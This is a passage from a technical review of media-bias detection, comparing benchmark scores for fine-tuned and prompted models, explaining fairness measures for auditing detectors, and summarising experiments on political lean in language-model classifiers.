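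The two scores come from almost entirely different texts, since the base version that Sar and Roy used lacks BIGNEWS. The scores probably also use different formulas. The 0.711 is an F1 averaged across datasets. Sar and Roy divided their texts at random into 18 chunks and averaged a "macro-F1" across them, without defining the term. They most likely meant F1 averaged across classes, which is the usual meaning of "macro", because they could hardly have averaged across datasets when the public version doesn't record which dataset each text came from.

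On balanced data, a detector that flags everything has an ordinary F1 of 0.67 but a class-averaged F1 of only 0.33. To reach a class-averaged F1 of 0.706, a detector must be right about 71% of the time. But it can have an ordinary F1 of 0.704 with an accuracy of only 62%, if it catches 90% of the biased texts and wrongly flags two thirds of the others. Llama may therefore have done better or worse than ConvBERT.

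Sar and Roy also drew on the test data for the prompt, choosing its two worked examples from texts that the model had misclassified. Two texts out of 17,704 can't change the score much, but the rules might. One rule allows short phrases naming partisan sources, such as "Fox News reports", to count as biased, which encourages the model to judge a text by the outlet it mentions.

Sar and Roy call the method chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means that a model writes out its reasoning before answering. But they instructed Llama to give only the label, so the improvement probably came from the examples and rules. The improvement was small, but the longer prompt beat the plain instruction in 15 of the 18 chunks and tied in two.

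### Why BABE scores range from 0.76 to 0.93

Most recent work on fine-tuning uses BABE, the dataset of about 3,700 news sentences labelled by trained students. To compensate for its small size, Horych, Wessel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, first trained RoBERTa on 59 related tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and stereotypes, with 1.2 million sentences in all. After fine-tuning on BABE, the model averaged 0.841 over 30 runs with different random seeds, while plain RoBERTa averaged 0.808. The repeated runs make this one of the best-supported gains in the field.

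On MBIB, the same approach averaged 0.769 over the eight tasks, an improvement that Horych and colleagues call marginal. The best pooled scores from 2023 average 0.772, but they come from different models on different tasks. An average can't show whether a model improved on political or gender bias.

The highest published score on BABE is 0.926, from bias-detector, a RoBERTa model that Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh fine-tuned without extra pre-training. Their paper, *To Bias or Not to Bias* (May 2025), used five-fold cross-validation and reported 0.836 for DA-RoBERTa. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, December 2025) tested the same two detectors on BABE's test split, and bias-detector scored 0.852.

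*Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) reports a score of 0.85 for a RoBERTa model trained by adjusting only a small set of added weights. *HierBias* (Li, Yan and Dong, 2026) reports 0.853 for a model that also reads the surrounding sentences, and 0.831 for bias-detector.

| Tested by | Plain RoBERTa | DA-RoBERTa | bias-detector |
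|---|---|---|---|
| Horych and colleagues, March 2024 | 0.808 | 0.778 | |
| Ghosh and colleagues, May 2025 | | 0.836 | 0.926 |
| Ghosh, December 2025 | | 0.823 | 0.852 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 0.763 | 0.814 | 0.831 |
| Fahs and colleagues, 2026 | 0.85 | | |

DA-RoBERTa's scores differ by almost six points between papers, and plain RoBERTa's by almost nine. A new detector's lead of two or three points over an old one is therefore weak evidence that it is better if their scores come from different papers.

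The 0.926 stands out, especially since bias-detector is a plain RoBERTa model fine-tuned on BABE. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fine-tuned it on the full dataset, so it is unclear whether the model had already seen the sentences in each test fold. If they had trained it on three quarters of BABE and scored it on the whole dataset, an F1 of about 0.95 on the familiar sentences and 0.85 on the rest would give roughly 0.926. That is a guess, but 0.85 is the safer estimate of its F1 on new sentences.

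Ghosh's December figures imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 559 of them biased. Bias-detector missed 111 of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 37 of the 441 others, or 8%. DA-RoBERTa missed 165 and wrongly flagged 12, or 3%. Ghosh gives the false-positive rates as 15.6% and 5.7%, but these are shares of the sentences he sampled for closer analysis. A newsroom worried about false accusations of bias might well prefer DA-RoBERTa, despite its lower F1.

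Ghosh used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the predicted probability of bias. The most influential words for bias-detector included "boasted", "bloated", "dubious" and "antisemitic". On average, individual words had more influence in its false alarms than in its correct detections. The word "illegal" raised the predicted probability in both cases. The detector seems to have learned something close to a list of loaded words, which works well on BABE because the students mostly marked loaded wording.

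### Fine-tuned against zero-shot

Some papers use "zero-shot" for a method that involves no prompt in the usual sense. Fahs and colleagues took models trained to judge whether one statement follows from another and had them score the conclusions "This example is biased" and "This example is not biased" for each BABE sentence. The conclusion with the higher score became the label. A RoBERTa model reached 0.63, and the other three scored 0.49 or 0.50, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning raised scores by 0.22 to 0.28 for the three types of model tested with and without it.

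Fahs and colleagues suggest that loaded wording often doesn't change a sentence's factual claim, so the claim itself doesn't imply that the sentence is biased. But they tried only one wording of the two conclusions. Banik and colleagues (2025) had a similar RoBERTa model sort posts about Israel and Palestine into seven categories. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 42% when they added definitions to the categories.

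Language models that follow instructions do better, but F1 can overstate their performance. Menzner and Leidner (2024), in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*, tested GPT-4 on 1,551 sentences from MBIC, submitted singly or in groups of ten. Crowd workers had labelled about two thirds of the sentences biased. The last column and bottom row of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

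| GPT-4 received | Biased sentences caught | Unbiased sentences wrongly flagged | F1 | Class-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 1,003 of 1,018 | 415 of 533 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Ten sentences at a time | 739 of 1,018 | 138 of 532 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| (Flagging everything) | 1,018 of 1,018 | 533 of 533 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

GPT-4 got its highest ordinary F1 score when it was given one sentence at a time. But it wrongly flagged 78% of the unbiased sentences as biased, and its score was only three points higher than that of a program that flags everything. When it was given ten sentences at a time, it wrongly flagged 26%, perhaps because it could compare them with each other.

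The prompt defined nine kinds of bias, which may have led the models to flag more sentences. When Menzner and Leidner removed the definitions, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 344 unbiased sentences instead of 460, while its F1 hardly changed (0.793 against 0.790). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on just 50 groups of ten sentences reduced false flags further, from 86% of unbiased sentences to 35%, but the model also caught fewer of the biased ones (79%, down from 95%).

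The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, which Banik and colleagues tested on the posts about Israel and Palestine. It chose the same category as the annotators 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34, the best result among the models used without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 77% accuracy and an F1 of 0.774. The annotators' kappa with each other, before they discussed their disagreements, was 0.65 to 0.68.

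The 22-point gap between GPT-5 and RoBERTa is only a rough comparison, because Banik and colleagues measured GPT-5 on texts from the training set and RoBERTa on the test set. They also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase posts from the rarer categories to enlarge the data. If they did this before setting the test posts aside, the test set may contain near-copies of RoBERTa's training examples.

In a smaller test, GPT-5 classified posts with 68% accuracy but a class-averaged F1 of only 0.12. Most of the posts were unbiased or unclear, so a model could be right most of the time while missing nearly all the rarer categories. With the annotation guidelines added, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 63%, though that test used a different number of posts.

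Fine-tuned models score higher in most of these comparisons, but they have an advantage that has little to do with understanding bias. They are trained on labels from the same annotators who supply the correct answers for the test, so they can learn habits peculiar to that group. Prompted models don't get this training. Newer models have also overtaken the prompted models tested here (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-5), so these scores don't set a limit on what current models can do.

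### From BABE to BASIL

If a detector has learned to recognise bias in general, it should also work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Fahs and colleagues tested this by running their BABE-trained models on BASIL, a set of 300 news articles in which annotators marked biased passages. They counted a sentence as biased if it contained a marked passage.

| Model | Class-averaged F1 on BABE | Class-averaged F1 on BASIL |
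|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The fine-tuned models lost 15 to 21 points. Fahs and colleagues name three possible causes but say their study design can't separate them. BASIL covers different events and topics. Its labels include informational bias, meaning slanted choices of detail in plain language, while BABE's labels mainly concern wording. Turning marked passages into sentence labels may also have introduced errors.

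The second cause could have a large effect. Informational bias accounts for most of BASIL's 1,727 marked passages, so a detector that had learned only to spot loaded words would probably miss most of what BASIL counts as biased. Fahs and colleagues propose testing on the loaded-wording passages alone. An earlier experiment similarly counted informational bias as "not biased", but its BABE-trained classifier still had an MCC of only 0.17 on BASIL, so changing the labels doesn't solve the problem.

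BASIL also has a smaller share of biased sentences. At most 22% of its 7,987 sentences, by Horych and colleagues' count, can contain a marked passage, compared with more than half of the sentences in Ghosh's BABE test. A detector that correctly classifies 85% of biased sentences and 85% of unbiased ones would have a class-averaged F1 of 0.85 on a balanced test but only about 0.80 on BASIL. With more unbiased sentences, false alarms make up a larger share of the sentences it flags. That alone would account for five of the 15 points that RoBERTa lost.

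The zero-shot RoBERTa model also scored nine points lower on BASIL than on BABE. It never trained on BABE, so overfitting to BABE's topics or style can't explain the drop. BASIL therefore seems to be a harder test.

Li and colleagues report much smaller losses. Their own model's score fell from 0.853 to 0.769, and the scores of the other language models they list fell by seven to nine points. These figures call for caution because they include an MCC of around 0.6 for BABE-trained detectors on BASIL, far above the 0.17 in the earlier experiment. They also rely on labels for types of bias in BABE, but Fahs and colleagues write that BABE has no such labels.

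Training a model on several kinds of bias doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting each one. Horych and colleagues grouped their 59 tasks into nine families, such as gender bias and fake news, and trained on two families at a time. Adding a second family to the gender tasks lowered gender scores by about 1% on average. Training on all 59 tasks together did improve scores on BABE, so a large variety of tasks seems to help, but learning about one kind of bias may do little for detecting another.

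### What 0.85 means when annotators disagree

A detector can score 0.85 on BABE even though agreement among the annotators was only 0.40 (alpha), because detectors are scored against the annotators' combined label, which is more stable than any one person's opinion.

Suppose, for simplicity, that half the sentences are biased, every sentence has one correct label, and annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate. An alpha of 0.40 then means that two annotators agree on 70% of sentences and each is right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of five such annotators would be right about 95% of the time. On these assumptions, a detector with an accuracy of 85% is slightly better than a typical annotator, and a perfect detector would score only about 95%, because about one majority label in 20 would be wrong.

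A detector's high score is encouraging if annotators disagree because they were careless or the task is difficult. If they disagree about what counts as bias, many sentences have no correct label. When 55% of annotators call a sentence biased, a detector that flags it is scored as correct, although almost half the annotators would object. In that case, a high score means that the detector predicts the majority view of one group of annotators, such as the students who labeled BABE.

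Researchers could learn more by reporting separate scores for sentences on which annotators all agreed and sentences on which they split. Errors on unanimous sentences are harder to excuse, because an error on a split sentence may only mean that the detector's label matched the minority's. Two detectors with the same F1 could differ greatly in how many of their errors fall on unanimous sentences.

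## Measuring fairness with bias labels: definitions and worked examples

An error-rate gap is one of several measures a fairness audit can use. Most come from research on lending, criminal justice and online abuse. A detector can pass one measure while failing another.

### Gaps in error rates

The most direct measures compare how often a detector makes each kind of mistake:

false-positive rate = unbiased texts flagged ÷ all unbiased texts

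miss rate (or false-negative rate) = biased texts not flagged ÷ all biased texts

An auditor calculates both rates for each group, then subtracts one group's rates from the other's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a standard called "equalized odds", which a detector satisfies if both gaps are zero. The paper also proposed a weaker standard, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a publisher, the good outcome is to go unflagged, so the closest equivalent is that fair articles have the same false-positive rate in each group.

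Suppose two models classify 100 left-slanted, 100 right-slanted and 200 neutral texts.

| | Left-slanted texts flagged | Right-slanted texts flagged | Neutral texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 0.80 |

Both models catch 160 of the 200 slanted texts and wrongly flag 40 neutral ones, so precision and recall are also 0.80 for both. But model A misses 20% of the slanted texts on each side, while model B misses none from the left and 40% from the right. If a dataset merges "left" and "right" into "biased", as MBIB does, an auditor can't tell the two models apart because their confusion tables are identical. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap in real models, which identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0%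 of "Far Right" content.

Model A might still be unfair, because its 40 false alarms could all be neutral articles about one party. An auditor couldn't detect this from the labels "left", "right" and "neutral". To calculate a false-positive gap, the auditor has to group the neutral texts another way, for example by the party they discuss or the outlet that published them.

The size of a gap also depends on whether the auditor subtracts the error rates or divides them. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) compare five face recognition algorithms in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*. One algorithm failed on 4.2% of white women and 1.2% of white men. Its difference between the two groups (3.0 percentage points) was the smallest of the five, but its ratio (3.5) was the largest.

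### Equal flagging rates and calibration

Equal flagging rates, or demographic parity, is a simpler standard:

flagging gap = share of group A's texts flagged − share of group B's texts flagged

An auditor can calculate this gap without any bias labels. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), whoever commissions the audit chooses a tolerance, and a model passes if the gap stays within it. In one of the paper's tests, a language model flagged online comments about Muslims as toxic 23 percentage points more often than comments about Christians. An auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether the model was unfair to Muslims or people had written more abuse about them.

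Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups, can rule out a perfect classifier. If half of one group's articles are biased and a tenth of the other's are, a perfect detector would flag 50% and 10% and fail the test. A detector could also pass by flagging the right articles in one group and random ones in the other, as long as the rates matched. For political news, requiring equal rates makes sense only if both sides are equally slanted, which is often disputed.

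Calibration applies to detectors that give a probability. Among texts that receive a score of 0.7, about 70% should be biased, and this should hold within each group. A related standard, predictive parity, requires equal precision, so that a flag is equally likely to be right in every group. This matters most to readers, who have to decide whether to believe the flag.

### Why the measures conflict

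Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 on both sides, so it satisfies equalized odds. Each side publishes 1,000 articles, but one side publishes more biased articles than the other.

| Share of articles biased | Biased articles flagged | Unbiased articles flagged | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 0.31 | 26% |

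Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.31, so most of the flags on the less biased side are wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links these quantities, where p is the share of texts that are biased:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If the auditor required a precision of 0.80 for both sides and kept recall at 0.80, the false-positive rate on the less biased side would have to be 2.2%, almost 18 points lower than on the other side. When p differs between the groups, an imperfect detector cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates.

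Chouldechova wrote about a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements were correct because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, 51% for the Black defendants in the data and 39% for the white ones.

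Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. If a media bias detector is calibrated within each group, gives biased texts the same average score in both groups, and does the same for unbiased texts, then either it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of biased texts. Even meeting the three conditions approximately requires being close to one of these two cases.

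An auditor can avoid the conflict between equal false-positive rates and equal precision by building a test in which half of each side's texts are biased. The conflict returns when a newsroom uses the detector on ordinary articles, if the share of biased articles differs between the sides. The choice of measure therefore depends on who would be harmed by the errors. If a platform reduces the reach of flagged articles, publishers of fair articles have good reason to care most about false-positive rates. If the flags are only advice to readers, equal precision seems more important.

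### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

All of these measures except calibration can change when the threshold for flagging a text changes. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, avoid this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) by using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text (here, a toxic one) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means the detector ranks every such pair correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. They also released 1.8 million online comments labeled for toxicity, 450,000 of which were also labeled for the identity groups mentioned.

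They define three AUC measures, which differ in whether the texts mention the group being audited.

| Measure | Positive texts | Negative texts | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Do not mention it | Mention the group | Harmless texts about the group score too high, causing false alarms |
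| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Do not mention it | Toxic texts about the group score too low, causing misses |

An early version of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier shows why one AUC isn't enough. On artificial test sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43. The classifier separated toxic sentences containing the word from harmless ones, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences without the word. Retraining raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91.

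Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless texts about a group with other harmless texts. Their "average equality gap" is 0 if neither set tends to score higher and 0.5 if every text about the group scores higher than every other text. For "homosexual", the gap was still 0.45 after retraining. Harmless sentences with that word no longer scored higher than many toxic ones, but they still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences. With a lower threshold, the classifier could wrongly flag them as toxic more often than the others.

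With many groups, researchers often want a single number. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduces a hate speech benchmark, combines the groups' AUCs with a power mean:

combined score = (average of AUC^p)^(1/p)

A power mean with a strongly negative exponent p gives the most weight to the groups with the lowest scores. For AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60, the ordinary mean is 0.83, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.72. Neither number shows which group has the low score, so an audit should still report each group's AUC separately.

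In a media bias audit, the "group" could be articles about one party or sentences about women. But these measures require a score for every text. A prompted language model that prints only "biased" or "not biased" doesn't provide one, unless researchers can obtain the probabilities behind its answer.

### When annotators make more mistakes on one side

All these measures except equal flagging rates assume that the bias labels are correct, which Borkan and colleagues warn is a significant assumption. Labeling mistakes are worse when they are more common on one side, because mistakes that are equally common on both sides distort the error rates but may not create a gap between them.

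Suppose a test contains 100 biased and 100 unbiased texts from the left and the same number from the right, and the annotators wrongly label 20 of the biased left-wing texts "neutral". A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 biased texts on each side. On the left, 20 of those flags count as false alarms, out of 120 texts labelled neutral, so the measured false-positive rate is 17%. On the right, the rate is zero. The audit therefore shows a 17-point gap for a detector that made no mistakes, while a detector that copied the annotators' errors would get a perfect score. Mislabelling five or six of the 100 biased left-wing texts would be enough to create a gap of about five points.

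Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how far such errors can mislead an audit. They studied criminal risk scores, where researchers know who was arrested again but not who committed another crime. Their formulas also fit this example. If an auditor knew that 20 of the 120 "neutral" left-wing texts were really biased, but not which 20, the detector's true false-positive rate and miss rate could each be anywhere from 0 to 20%. At one extreme, the 20 mislabelled texts are the same 20 that looked like false alarms, so the detector made no errors. At the other, it flagged none of the mislabelled texts, so all 20 false alarms are real and it also missed 20 biased texts.

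Collecting more texts with the same labels wouldn't narrow this range. Auditors could instead have a politically mixed panel relabel a sample from each side, or report how many labelling errors it would take to erase the gap they found.

### How many texts an audit needs

Even with perfect labels, a gap can arise by chance. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of texts needed in each group, where e₁ and e₂ are the groups' true error rates:

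n = ½ × [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are common choices. With them, the audit would detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time and, when no gap exists, would report one 5% of the time.

| True error rates | Gap | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 22% | 2 points | about 6,500 |
| 20% and 25% | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | about 420 |
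| 20% and 30% | 10 points | about 290 |

A miss rate is calculated only from biased texts. Measuring a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% takes 1,090 biased texts from each side. If one article in ten is biased, the auditor needs labels for about 10,900 articles per side to find that many.

Many datasets are too small for this. The BABE test described earlier had 441 unbiased sentences. Even if these were split evenly between the two sides, an audit with the same 80% chance of success could detect only a gap of 20% against 32% or larger.

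*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) calculates that if a system is five points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, it would take 11,903 examples to detect the bias with 95% confidence. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this purpose, had 3,160, enough to detect only gaps of 9.75 points or more. However, the calculation assumes the greatest possible variation in the results. With error rates of 20% and 25%, the same formula gives about 2,750 examples in total, much closer to the 2,180 in the table above.

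These figures assume that the texts are independent, but articles from one outlet or about one event tend to share the same errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average score. An audit affected to the same degree would need about nine times as many texts for the same precision. BIGNEWS is an extreme case. It has more than two million articles, but its left group comes from five outlets and its right group from three, so comparing them shows little about left-wing and right-wing outlets in general.

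Counterfactual pairs reduce the number of texts needed, because the two versions of a text share most of what makes it easy or hard to classify. If errors on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a gap between error rates of 20% and 25% takes about 550 pairs, or 1,100 texts, half as many as with unrelated texts. Miller recommends a similar method for comparing two models on the same questions.

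### The problem of the neutral baseline

A larger sample can't settle what "neutral" means. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that political bias usually means a deviation from neutrality, and argues that political bias can't be clearly defined unless neutrality is. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds that moderate views are themselves a political position and that staying silent tends to favour the stronger side. Anthropic tests its Claude models for political bias but acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

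Neutrality can also mean different things that conflict. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) compares the clash between fairness measures to the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects can't all be achieved together. For instance, if a newspaper investigated two parties by the same rules and one had more scandals, the coverage would still hurt that party more.

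Where annotators place the political centre also affects detectors' error rates. Suppose two teams put a set of articles in the same order from left to right, but one team places the centre further to the right. That team would label the articles between the two centres left-leaning, while the other would label them neutral or right-leaning. A detector trained on one team's labels would show a political lean when tested on the other's, even if the error rates were calculated correctly.

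One response is to compare positions without deciding which is neutral. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 language models to vote on bills, decide court cases and answer survey questions, and compared their answers with those of American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. This let them place a model between two groups of legislators without calling any position neutral. They also found that models which seemed moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions on individual topics that cancelled out, so an audit should report results for each topic separately.

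In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) instead compared each model with itself. They had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, topic and language, they trained a small classifier to distinguish supportive from opposing passages, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two. This "neutral point" shifted with the language of the prompt, so a model's neutral writing is not a stable baseline. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%, although the wording of individual prompts mattered more than either.

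Symmetry tests check whether a model treats matching texts or requests from opposite sides the same way. Anthropic uses paired prompts for this, and counterfactual pairs apply the same test to bias detectors. These tests don't require a definition of neutral, but the two versions must be comparable. Swapping the parties' names can turn a true sentence into a false one, which may justify a different label. A detector that flags every text as biased would also pass a symmetry test.

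When the output is a passage instead of a label, a grader must also judge whether the two responses are equally good. Amayuelas and colleagues had a language model grade 12,318 pairs of passages, and it rated 14.5% of them uneven. When they compared three graders on the same pairs, the share rated uneven ranged from about 3% to 14%, though the graders agreed on which topics were worst. Symmetry tests therefore seem better at locating a problem than at measuring its size. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement, in which GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one response had failed to engage with the request.

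A third option is to use public or expert judgment as the baseline. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers.

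Agreement between the parties is stronger evidence than complaints from one of them, because partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as slanted against their own side. But such agreement measures perceived slant, and people may perceive slant in an accurate statement that suits one party. A panel of experts could check the facts more carefully, though they would still have to decide which facts an article should include. Both baselines can also vary by country and year, so auditors need to state whose judgment they used.

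## Experiments on political lean in classifiers

The most direct way to test a detector for political lean is to give it articles already labelled left, center or right and check whether its mistakes lean left or right. This test is only as reliable as the labels, so other researchers have compared several models on the same articles, swapped a name in an otherwise unchanged text, or changed a model's training text.

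### Mistakes on articles from the left and the right

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on two collections of news articles, using the same instruction for every article. The first, FlipBias, contains 1,022 sets of articles from outlets such as the New York Times, HuffPost, Fox News and Townhall. Each set has a left, a center and a right article about the same event. Baly and colleagues assembled the second collection from AllSides.

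Lin and colleagues reasoned that a model with left-wing views would find left-wing articles unremarkable, and so would call more of them "center". They measured this with an index:

lean index = share of left articles called "center" − share of right articles called "center"

On FlipBias, GPT-3.5 called 60.5% of the left articles and about 54.5% of the right articles center, so the index was 0.06. If the team tested all 1,022 sets, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-3.5 also called left articles center more often than right ones on AllSides. A second index, for center articles, subtracts the share called "left" from the share called "right". It was only 0.01, a difference of about ten articles.

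Interpreting this as political lean assumes that the mistakes come from political bias in the model and not from the difficulty of judging articles. Lin and colleagues state this assumption openly, but there are good reasons to doubt it. If the left-leaning outlets publish more even-handed articles than the right-leaning ones, even a perfect detector would show a gap.

The left articles may also be harder to recognise. They average 1,111 tokens, compared with 794 for the right ones, and Lin and colleagues found that the slanted sentences in left articles tend to come late. Using three articles on the same event rules out differences in topic, but not either of these explanations.

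The direction of the lean also varies between models. Mistral, a small open model, tended to lean right on the same test. GPT-3.5 recognised right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones. Sakhawat and colleagues, however, found that other models recognised far-left content more often than far-right content.

Lin and colleagues then grouped the FlipBias articles into 152 topics. The index was 0.31 for articles on Barack Obama's policies and −0.58 for articles on media coverage of the Trump administration, which would mean a right-wing lean on the second topic. Many of these differences may be noise, though the −0.58 is harder to dismiss. A topic with 80 articles has only about 27 from each side, and among so many topics chance alone would produce a few gaps of 0.3 or more in each direction.

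### Why the debiasing attempts are hard to read

Lin and colleagues tried to remove the lean by changing the prompt and by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 labelled articles. In the table, "recognised as slanted" is the share of left- and right-leaning articles that the model labelled as leaning either way.

| Method | Lean index | Recognised as slanted | F1 | Class-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.06 | 15% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
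| Definitions of left and right added | 0.03 | 9% | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Nine example headlines added | 0.04 | 8% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Instruction to be unbiased added | 0.01 | 7% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned on left articles only | 0.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned on left, center and right equally | 0.00 | 90% | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Judged by the index alone, the instruction to be unbiased was the best of the prompts, cutting the index from 0.06 to 0.01. But with that instruction, the model also recognised fewer than half as many of the slanted articles. A model that labelled every article "center" would score zero on the index, so the improvement may only reflect less frequent use of the other labels.

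Fine-tuning had the opposite effect. The model trained only on left articles labeled every article "left". Its lean index was zero because it never labeled anything "center", and its F1 of 0.80 is what any program would get by flagging every article as slanted when two thirds of them are. The equal mixture brought a real gain in class-averaged F1, but that model labeled center articles "left" far more often than "right" (the companion index was −0.68). None of these attempts produced a detector that was both useful and even-handed.

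### The same war coverage, labelled by three models

Comparing models with each other requires no reference labels, so skewed labels can't distort the comparison. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models label about 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 on either Russia and Ukraine or Israel, Hamas and Palestine. One model was a BERT classifier already trained to detect political bias. The other two were language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which were prompted to answer "Left", "Right" or "Centre" without being given definitions of the terms.

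The models gave very different pictures of the same articles. This is how they labelled the Guardian's coverage after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas war:

| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 33% | 21% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33% | 62% | 5% |

Given these totals, any two of the models must have labelled at least 35% of the articles differently. A researcher who used only the BERT classifier would conclude that most of the Guardian's coverage of the war leaned right, though few of its readers would agree.

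The models also disagreed about how coverage changed between periods, even though a constant error in a model's labels would cancel out in such a comparison. The net score is the share of "right" labels minus the share of "left" labels. For the Guardian's coverage of Israel and Palestine, the BERT classifier's net score moved right, from −0.16 before the war to 0.12 during it. DeepSeek's moved left, from −0.44 to −0.57, as did Gemini's, from −0.19 to −0.28. The models split the same way on the BBC. Comparisons between the outlets were more consistent, as all three models placed the Guardian to the left of the BBC on both conflicts.

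Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models' "worldviews" partly explain the disagreement. That is possible, but the models may instead have interpreted the labels differently. The prompt didn't define "left", and its meaning isn't obvious in a report on an air strike. The BERT classifier also labelled each article by majority vote across overlapping pieces of 512 tokens, while the other models read it whole. No person labelled the articles, so the study can't show which model was wrong, or whether a model that labels most war reporting "center" is fair or just cautious. It does show that the choice of model can determine the conclusion of a media bias study.

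### One statement, several parties

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and made five versions of each. One version named no party, and the others named the Greens, the center-left SPÖ, the center-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Because the rest of the text stayed the same, it can't explain differences in the results between versions.

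Two GPT models and two Llama models then classified each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each model labelled every version ten times, and the researchers took the most frequent answer. The table shows the change from the version without a party, in percentage points.

| Party named | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −5.6 |
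| FPÖ | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Naming the ÖVP had a small negative effect that was statistically significant in only some analyses. Adding a party name was most likely to change the label of statements that the models had classified as neutral without one.

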